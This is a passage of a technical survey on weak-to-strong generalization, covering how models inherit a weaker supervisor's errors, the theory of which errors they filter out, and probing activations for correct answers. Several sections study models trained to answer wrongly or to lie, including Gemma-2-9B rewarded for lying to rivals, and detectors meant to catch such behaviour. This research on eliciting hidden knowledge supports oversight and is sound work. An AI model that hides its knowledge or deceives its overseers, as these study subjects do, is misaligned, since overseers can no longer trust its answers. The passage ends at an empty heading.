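Training a strong model on a weaker model's flawed labels can make the correct answer easier to read from the strong model's activations, even while the strong model still gives wrong answers. Burns and colleagues showed this using linear probes on the final layer's activations, with results averaged over some of their language tasks.

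| What the researchers trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on correct labels, leaving the pretrained model unchanged | 72% |
| The model on the supervisor's labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| The whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Both probes learned from correct labels, so the six-point difference comes from fine-tuning the model on the supervisor's flawed labels. That fine-tuning closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full training. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student's own answers after ordinary training on the supervisor's labels.

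In a simplified picture, the student's activations contain one direction, $c$, for the correct answer and another, $q$, for something that misleads the supervisor, such as answer length. Fine-tuning strengthens any direction that helps predict the labels. This makes $c$ much clearer because most labels are correct, but it also strengthens $q$ because some wrong labels follow it. Fine-tuning also trains the output layer to combine the two into a score such as $c+\beta q$, so the student answers wrongly whenever $\beta q$ outweighs $c$. A probe trained on correct labels can set $\beta$ to zero, leaving only $c$.

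The averages in the table don't show whether the probe was right on the questions where the student had copied a mistake. Later work on truth probes tested this more directly. The method also depends on trusted labels. EleutherAI instead trained probes on the supervisor's labels, using the pretrained student's activations, and discarded the 10% of the training data where the probe's predictions differed most from those labels. Students trained on the remaining data generally did worse than students trained on all of it. *Trust Functions* (2026) also uses internal activations to learn which of a supervisor's labels to trust.

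### Supervisors with different kinds of error

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the type of mistake a supervisor made. Their simplest test used linear classifiers trained on one language model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor received only some of the activations, for example the first 300 numbers, while the student received all of them and could therefore reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes exactly. For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy. They also combined the two types of error by randomly flipping some of the 300-number supervisor's labels.

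| Errors in the labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Much higher than the labels' accuracy |
| Mistakes the student can reproduce exactly | Little higher than the supervisor's |
| Reproducible mistakes plus random flips | Close to that of the supervisor without the flips |

The test in the last row comes closest to training with a real supervisor, who makes both kinds of mistake. In that test, the student removed the one-off errors but kept the quirk.

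PGR can hide this outcome. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 90% of the labels are right, 5% are wrong because of random slips, and 5% are wrong because they follow the length rule. A student that avoids all the random slips but fully learns the length rule would be right 95% of the time. If the ceiling is 100%, its PGR is 0.5, which would count as a good result in most of these experiments.

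A second test used full language models. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model. They flipped labels at random in one set. In the others, they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, or the questions on which a well-trained strong model was most or least confident. PGR varied greatly between these sets.

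The type of error also affected when students learned the mistakes. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and later began to copy its errors, while those trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's. A student can fit those labels by computing the right answer and reversing it for long questions, which is a simple rule for a model that can already answer the questions correctly. The confidence loss could help in some cases where errors were easy to copy.

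In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question, giving the supervisor's verdict and asking for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students had the same knowledge as before, but they could now match the labels most easily by repeating the stated verdict.

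### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may readily copy human supervisors' errors. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model to predict what people think and say, including their mistakes, but it doesn't teach the model to predict a smaller language model's mistakes. The students in their experiments may therefore have avoided copying the supervisor's errors partly because those errors were unfamiliar, so the results could be too optimistic about models that learn from people. The forum post *weak to strong generalization* argues that a sufficiently strong student will at some point learn a very weak teacher's errors, even though larger students copied fewer errors in the original experiments.

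A student may also share its supervisor's misconceptions before training starts. Goel and colleagues measured how much the two models' mistakes overlapped before training, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The more their mistakes overlapped on a task, the less the student gained from training on the supervisor's labels (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, but it was still −0.35 after the researchers controlled for those differences. They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Using one strong model to supervise another may therefore leave their shared errors in place, and neither the student's confidence nor its agreement with the supervisor would reveal them.

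Some of a student's mistakes arise during training rather than from its supervisor, so an auditor who attributed all of the student's confident errors to the supervisor would be wrong about some of them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases in which a student is confidently wrong although its supervisor was unsure. It tests four ways of training models on preference data, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These errors were most common where the student's scores varied widely. The statistical dependence between student and supervisor predicted them less well.

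### Filtering labels by consistency

A developer could try to remove wrong labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried this on mathematics problems, with Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising a stronger student, Llama 3 70B. The supervisor answered each problem ten times, and the researchers kept only the problems on which enough of its answers agreed. After training on these, the student answered the discarded problems. The researchers added its most consistent answers to the training data and trained the original student again.

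On GSM8K's word problems, PGR rose from 7.19% to 98.56% after the first stage and to 120.50% after the second. A value above 100% means the student beat the copy trained on the dataset's own solutions. Accuracy rose less, from 75.20% to 80.28% and then 81.50%. The supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 percentage points apart, so each extra point of accuracy added about 18 points of PGR.

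Strict filtering also removed many of the hardest problems. On a harder collection, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the student got worse when filtering passed a certain strictness. The filter would also keep errors caused by a quirk, because a supervisor that applies a wrong rule every time gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. It would discard correct answers that the supervisor gave less consistently.

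*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors whose errors come from training data with too few examples of a minority group. Its method instead retrains the student on the examples where the student is most confident. This could help while the student still has low confidence in the answers that the supervisor's rule gives, but a student that has learned the rule may be as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

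### Random and patterned errors compared

In 2026, several experiments tested patterned errors more directly. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a medical image model, to label images for smaller networks. They compared its labels with correct labels, some of which they had flipped at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. The table gives the differences in AUC.

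| Images | Effect of the model's errors compared with random flips |
|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 0.09 to 0.11 worse |
| Skin lesions | 0.08 to 0.20 worse |
| Chest X-rays | 0.03 to 0.04 better |

The exception arose because the model's labels for chest X-rays mostly distinguished normal scans from abnormal ones. This distinction was a crude guide to particular diseases, but it still carried information about many of them, and random flips destroyed that information. Patterned errors are therefore not always worse than random ones at the same error rate, and their effect depends on what else the student can learn from the pattern.

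In this study, larger students did not overcome the errors in their labels. On the tissue samples, six networks with between 8 and 89 million weights all had AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865 when most of their labels came from BiomedCLIP. Burns and colleagues may have seen different results because their students were large language models that already had much of the relevant knowledge, while these were small image networks. Correct labels helped far more than extra capacity. Once the researchers had about 100 expert labels for the tissue samples, adding BiomedCLIP's labels made the students worse.

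A model that already knows the right answers can still become less accurate when it is trained on wrong ones. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already solve many school mathematics problems, on GSM8K. A fixed rule supplied wrong answers for one part of the dataset, and the rest of the labels were correct. The training loss fell and levelled off as usual, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed that accuracy on the affected part declined.

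Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose a reason why students correct some errors and keep others. Scattered mistakes follow no simple pattern, but a student that learns a supervisor's consistent habit, such as rewarding agreement, can predict many ratings at once.

One remedy is to describe the evaluator's flaw in each training prompt, then describe a strict evaluator when people use the model. The test used one-digit additions in which a user proposes an answer and the model judges it. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly rejecting a wrong answer, but between 0.5 and 1.5 for wrongly accepting one, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was swayed. The rate of wrongful agreement was 47.9% without the descriptions and 21.6% with them, but the improvement appeared in only six of nine training runs. The original model's rate was already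 47.4%, so the experiment shows that flawed rewards failed to correct wrongful agreement, not that they caused it. The method also requires the developer to know the flaw well enough to describe it.

### Estimating where a supervisor goes wrong

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days.

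One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, tries to estimate the supervisor's errors explicitly. For each pair of answers, it combines two estimates:

$$P(y\mid \tilde y,x)\;\propto\;P(\tilde y\mid y,x)\;P(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the pair, $y$ is the correct label and $\tilde y$ is the supervisor's label. The last term is the student's prediction before training. The term before it is the probability that the supervisor would give this label if $y$ were correct. The method estimates this probability from features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models' predictions match. The student's prediction gets more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. The method then trains the student on the combined labels and repeats the process with the student's improved predictions.

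This method comes close to separating a supervisor's errors from the concept, but it can only find errors that its features help to predict and that the student doesn't share. None of the features records the length of an answer or the subject of a question, so it could not identify the medical length rule itself. It might still correct some of the affected labels if the student strongly preferred the better answers.

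The method did not carry over to a much larger model. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the score on held-out data rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that their way of asking for those preferences was too simple. The agents had also been able to submit predictions for scoring against correct labels as often as they liked, which would be impossible on tasks that people cannot judge.

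## A solvable model of which errors a student inherits

In the language-model experiments, students dropped some of a supervisor's errors and kept others, but large networks are too complicated for anyone to calculate which errors they will keep. Since 2024, theorists have done this calculation for a much simpler student, which can only adjust the weight it gives to each of a fixed set of features. This student keeps the errors it can express with those features and drops the rest.

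### Misfit between student and supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which every answer is a number. Their student is a pretrained network that retrains only its last layer on the supervisor's answers. If some setting of that layer would give the correct answers, and the student finds the best possible fit to its supervisor, then

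$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

Here, the student's or supervisor's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's.

In the geometric proof, each possible set of answers is a point in space. The points that the student can reach form a flat surface, and the supervisor's answers lie off it. Training takes the student to the point on the surface nearest the supervisor's answers. If the correct answers lie on the surface, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result.

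Charikar and colleagues tested this by predicting properties of molecules with a 12-layer student and two-layer supervisors. The student's improvement closely matched the misfit. But when they swapped the roles in a simulation, so that a poor model learned from a good one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. A large misfit alone therefore doesn't show whether a student has corrected its supervisor's mistakes or lost the supervisor's correct answers.

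They also proposed choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between error and misfit. On one molecular dataset, this method picked the best of eight supervisors, but calculating a supervisor's error requires correct labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the misfit result to classification, using KL divergence to measure misfit.

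### The part of an error that the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, dropped the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the supervisor's answers and $e=g-f$ the supervisor's error. The error splits into a part inside the student's surface and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

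$$\text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ means the average square over all inputs, and $A$ is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$, but it adds error $A$ from whatever part of the truth it cannot represent. It therefore has lower error than its supervisor only if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

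Random slips lie mostly outside the surface, because no simple combination of features is wrong on just those scattered examples. The formula assumes unlimited inputs, so the student cannot memorize individual examples. A quirk lies inside the surface if the student's features can express it. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' test in which the student could reproduce all its supervisor's mistakes and ended up little more accurate than the supervisor.

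Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with different amounts of error. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another. The student can represent only one of these directions, and $A$ is 2. If the larger error lies in the direction the student cannot represent, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If the larger error lies in the direction it can represent, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' 5.

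The less accurate supervisor can be the better one to learn from. Suppose one rater has an error of 9 outside the surface and 0.1 inside it, and another has 0.1 outside and 1 inside. The first rater's total error is about eight times as large, but it passes on a tenth as much error to the student. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can make the student's error beyond $A$ arbitrarily large relative to what it would be under the best weighting.

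### Two truths behind the same labels

An auditor would like to know how much of a supervisor's error lies inside the surface, but Li and Cai give an example in which unlabelled data is not enough to determine even whether the student has improved on its supervisor.

Each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Two supervisors give the answers

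$$g_1=2u+z+v,\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v$$

The student loses the $v$ term, so it learns $2u+z$ from the first supervisor and $-2u+z$ from the second. The truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its opposite, $-\tfrac12u-v$.

Because the flips are independent, the average square of $au+bz+cv$ is $a^2+b^2+c^2$. If the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, supervisor 1's error is $1.5u+z$, which has an average square of $2.25+1=3.25$. Its student's error is $1.5u+z-v$, with an average square of 4.25. If the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$, supervisor 1's error is $2.5u+z+2v$ and its student's is $2.5u+z+v$, with average squares of 11.25 and 8.25.

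| Source of the answers | Error if the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Error if the truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 1 | 1 |

Learning from supervisor 1 raises the error by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 3 in the second. In both cases the student drops the $v$ term from its supervisor's answers. That term was correct in the first case and had the wrong sign in the second.

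Even if the auditor collected unlimited inputs, recorded both supervisors' answers and trained any number of students on them, the two cases would look identical, because none of this depends on the truth. Any procedure for deciding whether supervisor 1's student has improved must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases. The misfit can't distinguish the cases either, because it is 1 in both.

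If the student can represent the truth, misfit does measure the improvement, but not the remaining error. Suppose the truth is $\tfrac12u$ or $-\tfrac12u$. Learning from supervisor 1 now lowers the error by 1 in either case, from 4.25 to 3.25 or from 8.25 to 7.25.

### Errors that supervisors share

Comparing several supervisors has a similar limit. The difference between two supervisors' answers, $g_1-g_2$, equals the difference between their errors, $e_1-e_2$, so any error they share cancels. If every rater favours long answers to the same degree, their disagreements will reveal their other habits but not this one. The shared error also affects which mixture of supervisors is best for the student, so an auditor choosing a mixture cannot ignore it.

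Some established methods assume that raters' errors are independent and estimate the raters' reliability from how often they agree. Li and Cai show that, with at least three supervisors, a version of this independence assumption leaves only one number unknown when choosing the mixture. A quirk that the supervisors share and the student can represent would violate the assumption, and we cannot tell from unlabelled data whether it holds.

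### The cost in trusted labels

A single trusted label would settle the coin-flip example, because the two possible truths have opposite signs on every input. A real auditor has no such list of two candidates, but may still need surprisingly few labels. For choosing a mixture of $m$ supervisors with $n$ trusted labels, Li and Cai prove that

$$\text{expected excess error}\;\le\;\frac{v_0^2\,(m-1)}{n}$$

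The excess is measured against the best possible mixture. $v_0^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. The bound does not depend on how many features the student has, because the auditor needs to learn about the truth only in directions where the candidate students differ. In the coin-flip example, the two students differ only in $u$, so the auditor can estimate the best mixture by averaging the product of $u$ and the trusted label. The expected excess error is $1/n$, or 0.01 with 100 labels. Without trusted labels, no method can guarantee an excess error below 0.25.

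Deciding whether students have improved on their supervisors is a separate problem. In Li and Cai's simulations, the auditor had to decide this for between 2 and 256 supervisors, with at most a 10% chance of making any mistake. When all the supervisors involved the same question about the truth, this took about 100 labels, regardless of the number of supervisors. When each involved a separate question, it took 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256. These figures depend on the simulated noise and the size of the improvements. Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many labels.

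Randomly chosen labels can also miss a rare quirk. If the quirk affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 100 trusted labels will contain no example of it about 90% of the time. An auditor who suspected a particular subject could sample more inputs from that subject, but Li and Cai's results cover only random samples.

With enough trusted labels, training on them alone works better. In the theory, flawed supervisors are worth using when trusted labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the truth and some mixture of the supervisors comes close to that truth. Xu and colleagues' results on tissue samples fit this pattern, since the medical model's labels did harm once about 100 expert labels were available.

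### Students that could copy everything

Li and Cai's results require squared loss and a linear learner. When a linear learner trains on a mixture of two sets of labels, its predictions are the same mixture of the predictions it would make after training on each set alone. Retraining a whole network usually breaks this linearity, and reward models normally use a different loss. All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data.

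The projection formula also does not explain how a large network could filter out its supervisor's errors. Such a network can represent almost any error, so the formula predicts almost no filtering. Other accounts attribute the filtering to how the student trains.

A student may inherit only some of its supervisor's errors because training stops before it has copied everything. In Oliveira and Paquette (2026), *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the student is an infinitely wide network that would reproduce its supervisor exactly if trained long enough. It learns different patterns at different speeds. For a pattern with speed $\psi$, the share learned after training for time $t$ is $1-e^{-\psi t}$. If the concept has a speed of 1 and an error has a speed of 0.01, stopping at $t=5$ gives the student 99% of the concept and 5% of the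 error.

At best, the student's error is about the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of roughly 0.01. But the supervisor in this model makes mistakes only because it has too few neurons. If the student learned a quirk at the same speed as the concept, it would have learned 99% of the quirk by the time training stopped.

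Regularization may also filter out some of a supervisor's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies students and supervisors that both use ridge regression, which shrinks a linear model's weights towards zero. A supervisor that shrinks its weights too little fits noise in its training data, and a student can remove some of that noise by shrinking further. If the supervisor shrinks them too much, it makes a systematic error, and a student using the same method cannot do better. A student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if the student's regularization suits the task better, for example by shrinking the weights on unimportant features more than those on important ones.

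With such students, a supervisor's error can even be useful. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every answer it learns. If the correct answer is always 1, the student answers 0.5 when trained on correct labels, but correctly answers 1 when trained by a supervisor who always answers 2.

Limited data can have the same effect as regularization. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave student and supervisor the same features and the same training method, with no regularization or early stopping. The student still did better when it received an intermediate number of the supervisor's labels. With too few labels, it learned too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learned the supervisor's noise.

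### A supervisor with a blind spot

None of these filters can restore what the supervisor's labels never contained. In Hara and Hino (2026), *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, the correct answer depends on a factor the supervisor has no access to. As this factor became more important, the student's true error rose, while its training and its agreement with the supervisor stayed exactly the same.

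Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a similar setting in which the supervisor is a model with a fixed bias. They prove that a student trained to match the supervisor's answers keeps a substantial error at any sample size. To address this, they train the supervisor to predict the student's errors on correctly labelled examples, correct the student by the predicted errors, and repeat.

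Suppose a supervisor's estimates are always half the true value, and the correct answer is 1. A student that copies the supervisor will always answer 0.5. With the new method, the supervisor estimates the student's error instead. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 1, which the supervisor estimates as 0.5, so the student moves to 0.5. The supervisor then estimates the remaining error of 0.5 as 0.25, and the student moves to 0.75. Each round halves the error. The method requires correct labels and a supervisor that can be retrained on new targets, so it suits supervisors that are models better than human raters.

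## Probing for correct answers in models trained to make errors

A model that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still compute the correct answers internally, as Burns and colleagues' probe results suggested. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested this directly by training language models to make known errors, then searching the models' activations for the correct answers.

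### Alice, Bob and twelve datasets

Each model learned to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, who are unrelated to the simulated raters in the influence experiment. The model should answer correctly when a prompt contains Alice's name and follow a wrong rule when it contains Bob's.

| Dataset | What the model judges | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Whether a city is its region's capital | The most populous city is the capital |
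| Hemisphere | Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | Cities with an eastern longitude are |
| Population | Whether a city has over 30,000 people | Cities in the ten most populous countries do |
| Authors | Whether a person wrote a book | The right first name is enough |
| Science questions | Whether an answer is right | It is right if the accompanying text contains it |
| Reviews | Whether a review is positive | It is positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words |
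| Sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | A word such as "not" means contradiction |
| Five types of arithmetic | Whether a result is correct | The first digit should be one higher |

For example, Bob accepts 42 as the sum of 3 and 29 and rejects 32. His mistakes are called quirks because they follow rules that a model can learn and apply to new questions. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with up to 12 billion weights. The first version of their study covered only addition, and they later added the other 11 datasets.

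### Training on Alice and testing on Bob

A linear probe turns the activations $h$ in one layer into a probability that a statement is true:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on prompts with Alice's name, using correct labels, and then applied the probe unchanged to prompts with Bob's name. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two differ on Bob's prompts, where the probe will give the correct answers if it learned to detect the truth and Bob's wrong answers if it learned to detect the model's output.

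The best probe used contrast pairs, which are two copies of the same prompt with opposite answers added, such as "True" and "False". The probe reads the activations at the added word in both copies, so it can compare how the model represents the two answers.

Mallen and Belrose scored probes and models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The models' own answers averaged 0.89 with Alice's name in the prompt and 0.53 with Bob's, and the best probe recovered 89% of that gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's difficult ones. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap and had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the models' own answers to Alice's difficult questions. In the first version of the paper, the best probe was a simpler one that used the difference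 between the average activations for true and false statements. It reached an AUC of 0.81 on difficult sums.

Results on individual tasks differed from the average. In the test without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 71% of the gap on modular addition and 98% on sentence pairs. On capitals and authors, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so the gap was too small for the percentage to mean much. Probes in the middle layers usually gave correct answers on Bob's prompts, but some probes in later layers gave Bob's answers.

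These models had therefore learned to give wrong answers without losing the correct ones. But the training made this likely, because the same model also had to answer correctly as Alice. The supervisor of the medical pairs gives a network no such reason to track the better answer when it is the shorter one. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that their experiments don't cover a related possibility, that a model always uses a mechanism that gives correct answers wherever people can check but doesn't track the truth.

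### Detecting Bob without examples of his errors

Mallen and Belrose also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, using only Alice's easy questions for training. They collected a probe's outputs at every layer into a list $x$ and measured how unusual that list was:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list for Alice's easy questions, and $\Sigma$ records how its entries vary together. This method is a form of anomaly detection, and its best versions distinguished Bob's difficult questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most datasets but reached only 0.83 on science questions and 0.88 on authors. The paper's first version reported over 0.99, but only for addition.

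The detectors may have been detecting the name instead of the error. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for erring ones. They fitted detectors on four of the truthful names and tested them on names not used in the fitting. On Mistral 7B, a standard detector did better than before only on modular addition, and often did much worse on other datasets.

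No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best average AUC was 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic errors were generally easy to detect. On reviews, the average detector did about as well as chance, although the models had clearly learned Bob's rule.

Most detectors also flagged the erring characters about as often when their answers were correct as when they were wrong. These detectors were therefore detecting an unusual state in the model rather than a mistake. If an auditor fitted such a detector on non-medical pairs, the detector might flag every medical pair simply for being medical.

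More usefully for an auditor, Johnston and colleagues noticed that the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for the erring characters. For a quirk like this, there may be a checkpoint from before the model learned the error, as there was for random errors in four-digit addition.

### When the labels mislead the probe

A probe can learn the labeller's mistakes, just as a student can. In the first version of their study, Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Bob's labels. Those probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice, so they no longer predicted the model's output. If an auditor trained a probe on the medical supervisor's labels, the probe could learn the length rule and make the same mistakes as the network.

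Correct labels can also mislead if they cover only cases in which the supervisor was right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. For allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on ally cases could learn either one.

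One model, Gemma-2-9B, had learned through rewards to lie to every rival in the test. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals. This might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth or had hidden it. But the prescribed answer for rivals is always the opposite of the truth, so the two AUCs must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1-\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}=0.994$$

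The probe recovered the prescribed answer almost perfectly. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the true bit, so the probe may only have recovered a copy of it. In earlier layers, probes trained only on allies also recovered the truth, which agrees with Mallen and Belrose's results.

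Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for each condition can make comparisons between conditions misleading. Probes fitted separately for each of 14 system prompts had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, as if some of the prompts had reversed the model's internal answer. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same prompts. An auditor comparing a model before and after training should therefore check whether a change comes from the model or from refitting the probe.

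To train a probe on both kinds of case, an auditor of the medical network would need trusted labels for some medical pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Those labels would already let the auditor find the errors by checking the network's answers. The probe would add evidence about whether the network also represents the better answer.

### Probes that find someone's opinion

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two halves of a contrast pair, the method minimizes

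$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from giving both answers 50%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this objective does not single out the truth. Let $h$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions a banana. If a probe outputs $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$, the first term becomes $(h-h)^2=0$. The other term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that detects mentions of bananas therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, as does a probe for any other yes-or-no feature it can read from the activations.

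In experiments, the methods found whichever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to film reviews saying whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. In another test, the researchers stated in the prompt that Alice always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, reproduced her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well. The researchers caution that a probe may not be detecting Alice's belief itself. In the film reviews, it could be detecting whether the word "positive" appears twice.

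This is a serious problem for an audit, because training on a supervisor's labels encourages a model to represent what the supervisor would say, and that opinion is as consistent as the truth. Supervised probes worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but they need accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose's results also suggest that trusted labels are more useful than larger amounts of unlabelled data. In their harder test, CCS recovered 53% of the gap when they fitted it only on Alice's easy questions and 16% when they fitted it on all the questions, including Bob's.

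Later methods have not solved the problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions with the aim of generalizing to hard ones. They built datasets that had a feature more prominent than the truth, unbalanced training sets, or questions the model could not answer definitely. No method performed reliably well on any of these, and combining methods only partly helped.

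### Control tasks

A probe may also produce an answer that the model never computed, because the probe has learned to do the task itself, as Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe did with handwritten digits. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same type of probe to predict those tags. The model cannot have learned random tags, so the probe has to memorize them.

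| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have memorized most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that a probe with low selectivity may have used features unrelated to the property under study.

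An auditor of the medical network could assign a random label to each disease and see how well a probe learns those labels. But high selectivity would not show that the probe detects the right property. The activations also encode the length of an answer, so a probe for length could be selective too. The auditor could also train the same type of probe on the model from before it was trained on the supervisor's labels. If that probe finds the correct answers equally well, the model did not learn to represent them from the supervisor's labels.

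### Information that the model does not use

Even when the activations do contain the correct answer, the model's output may not depend on it. Mallen and Belrose tested this by reversing the part of the activations that a probe reads:

$$h'=h-2\big((h-\mu)\cdot w\big)w$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The formula reflects each activation across the average along $w$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model relies on that direction, its answers should change.

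Reversing the difference-in-means direction changed the models' answers much more than reversing the directions found by logistic regression, although logistic regression probes had recovered the most correct answers from contrast pairs. The effects were also relatively small in the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probes had generalized best. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. The researchers note that a reversal in a middle layer can disturb later layers in unintended ways, so the model may still use a direction even if reversing it has a weak effect.

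If a probe gives the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, the auditor learns that the correct answer can be read from the activations. The error could still have come from somewhere other than the supervisor, such as pretraining. To trace it to the supervisor, the auditor must test the model on held-out questions and compare it with a copy trained on trusted labels, and neither step requires a probe. A model can also learn a supervisor's mistake without representing the correct answer at all, in which case even a perfect probe would not find that answer.

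### How well truth probes transfer

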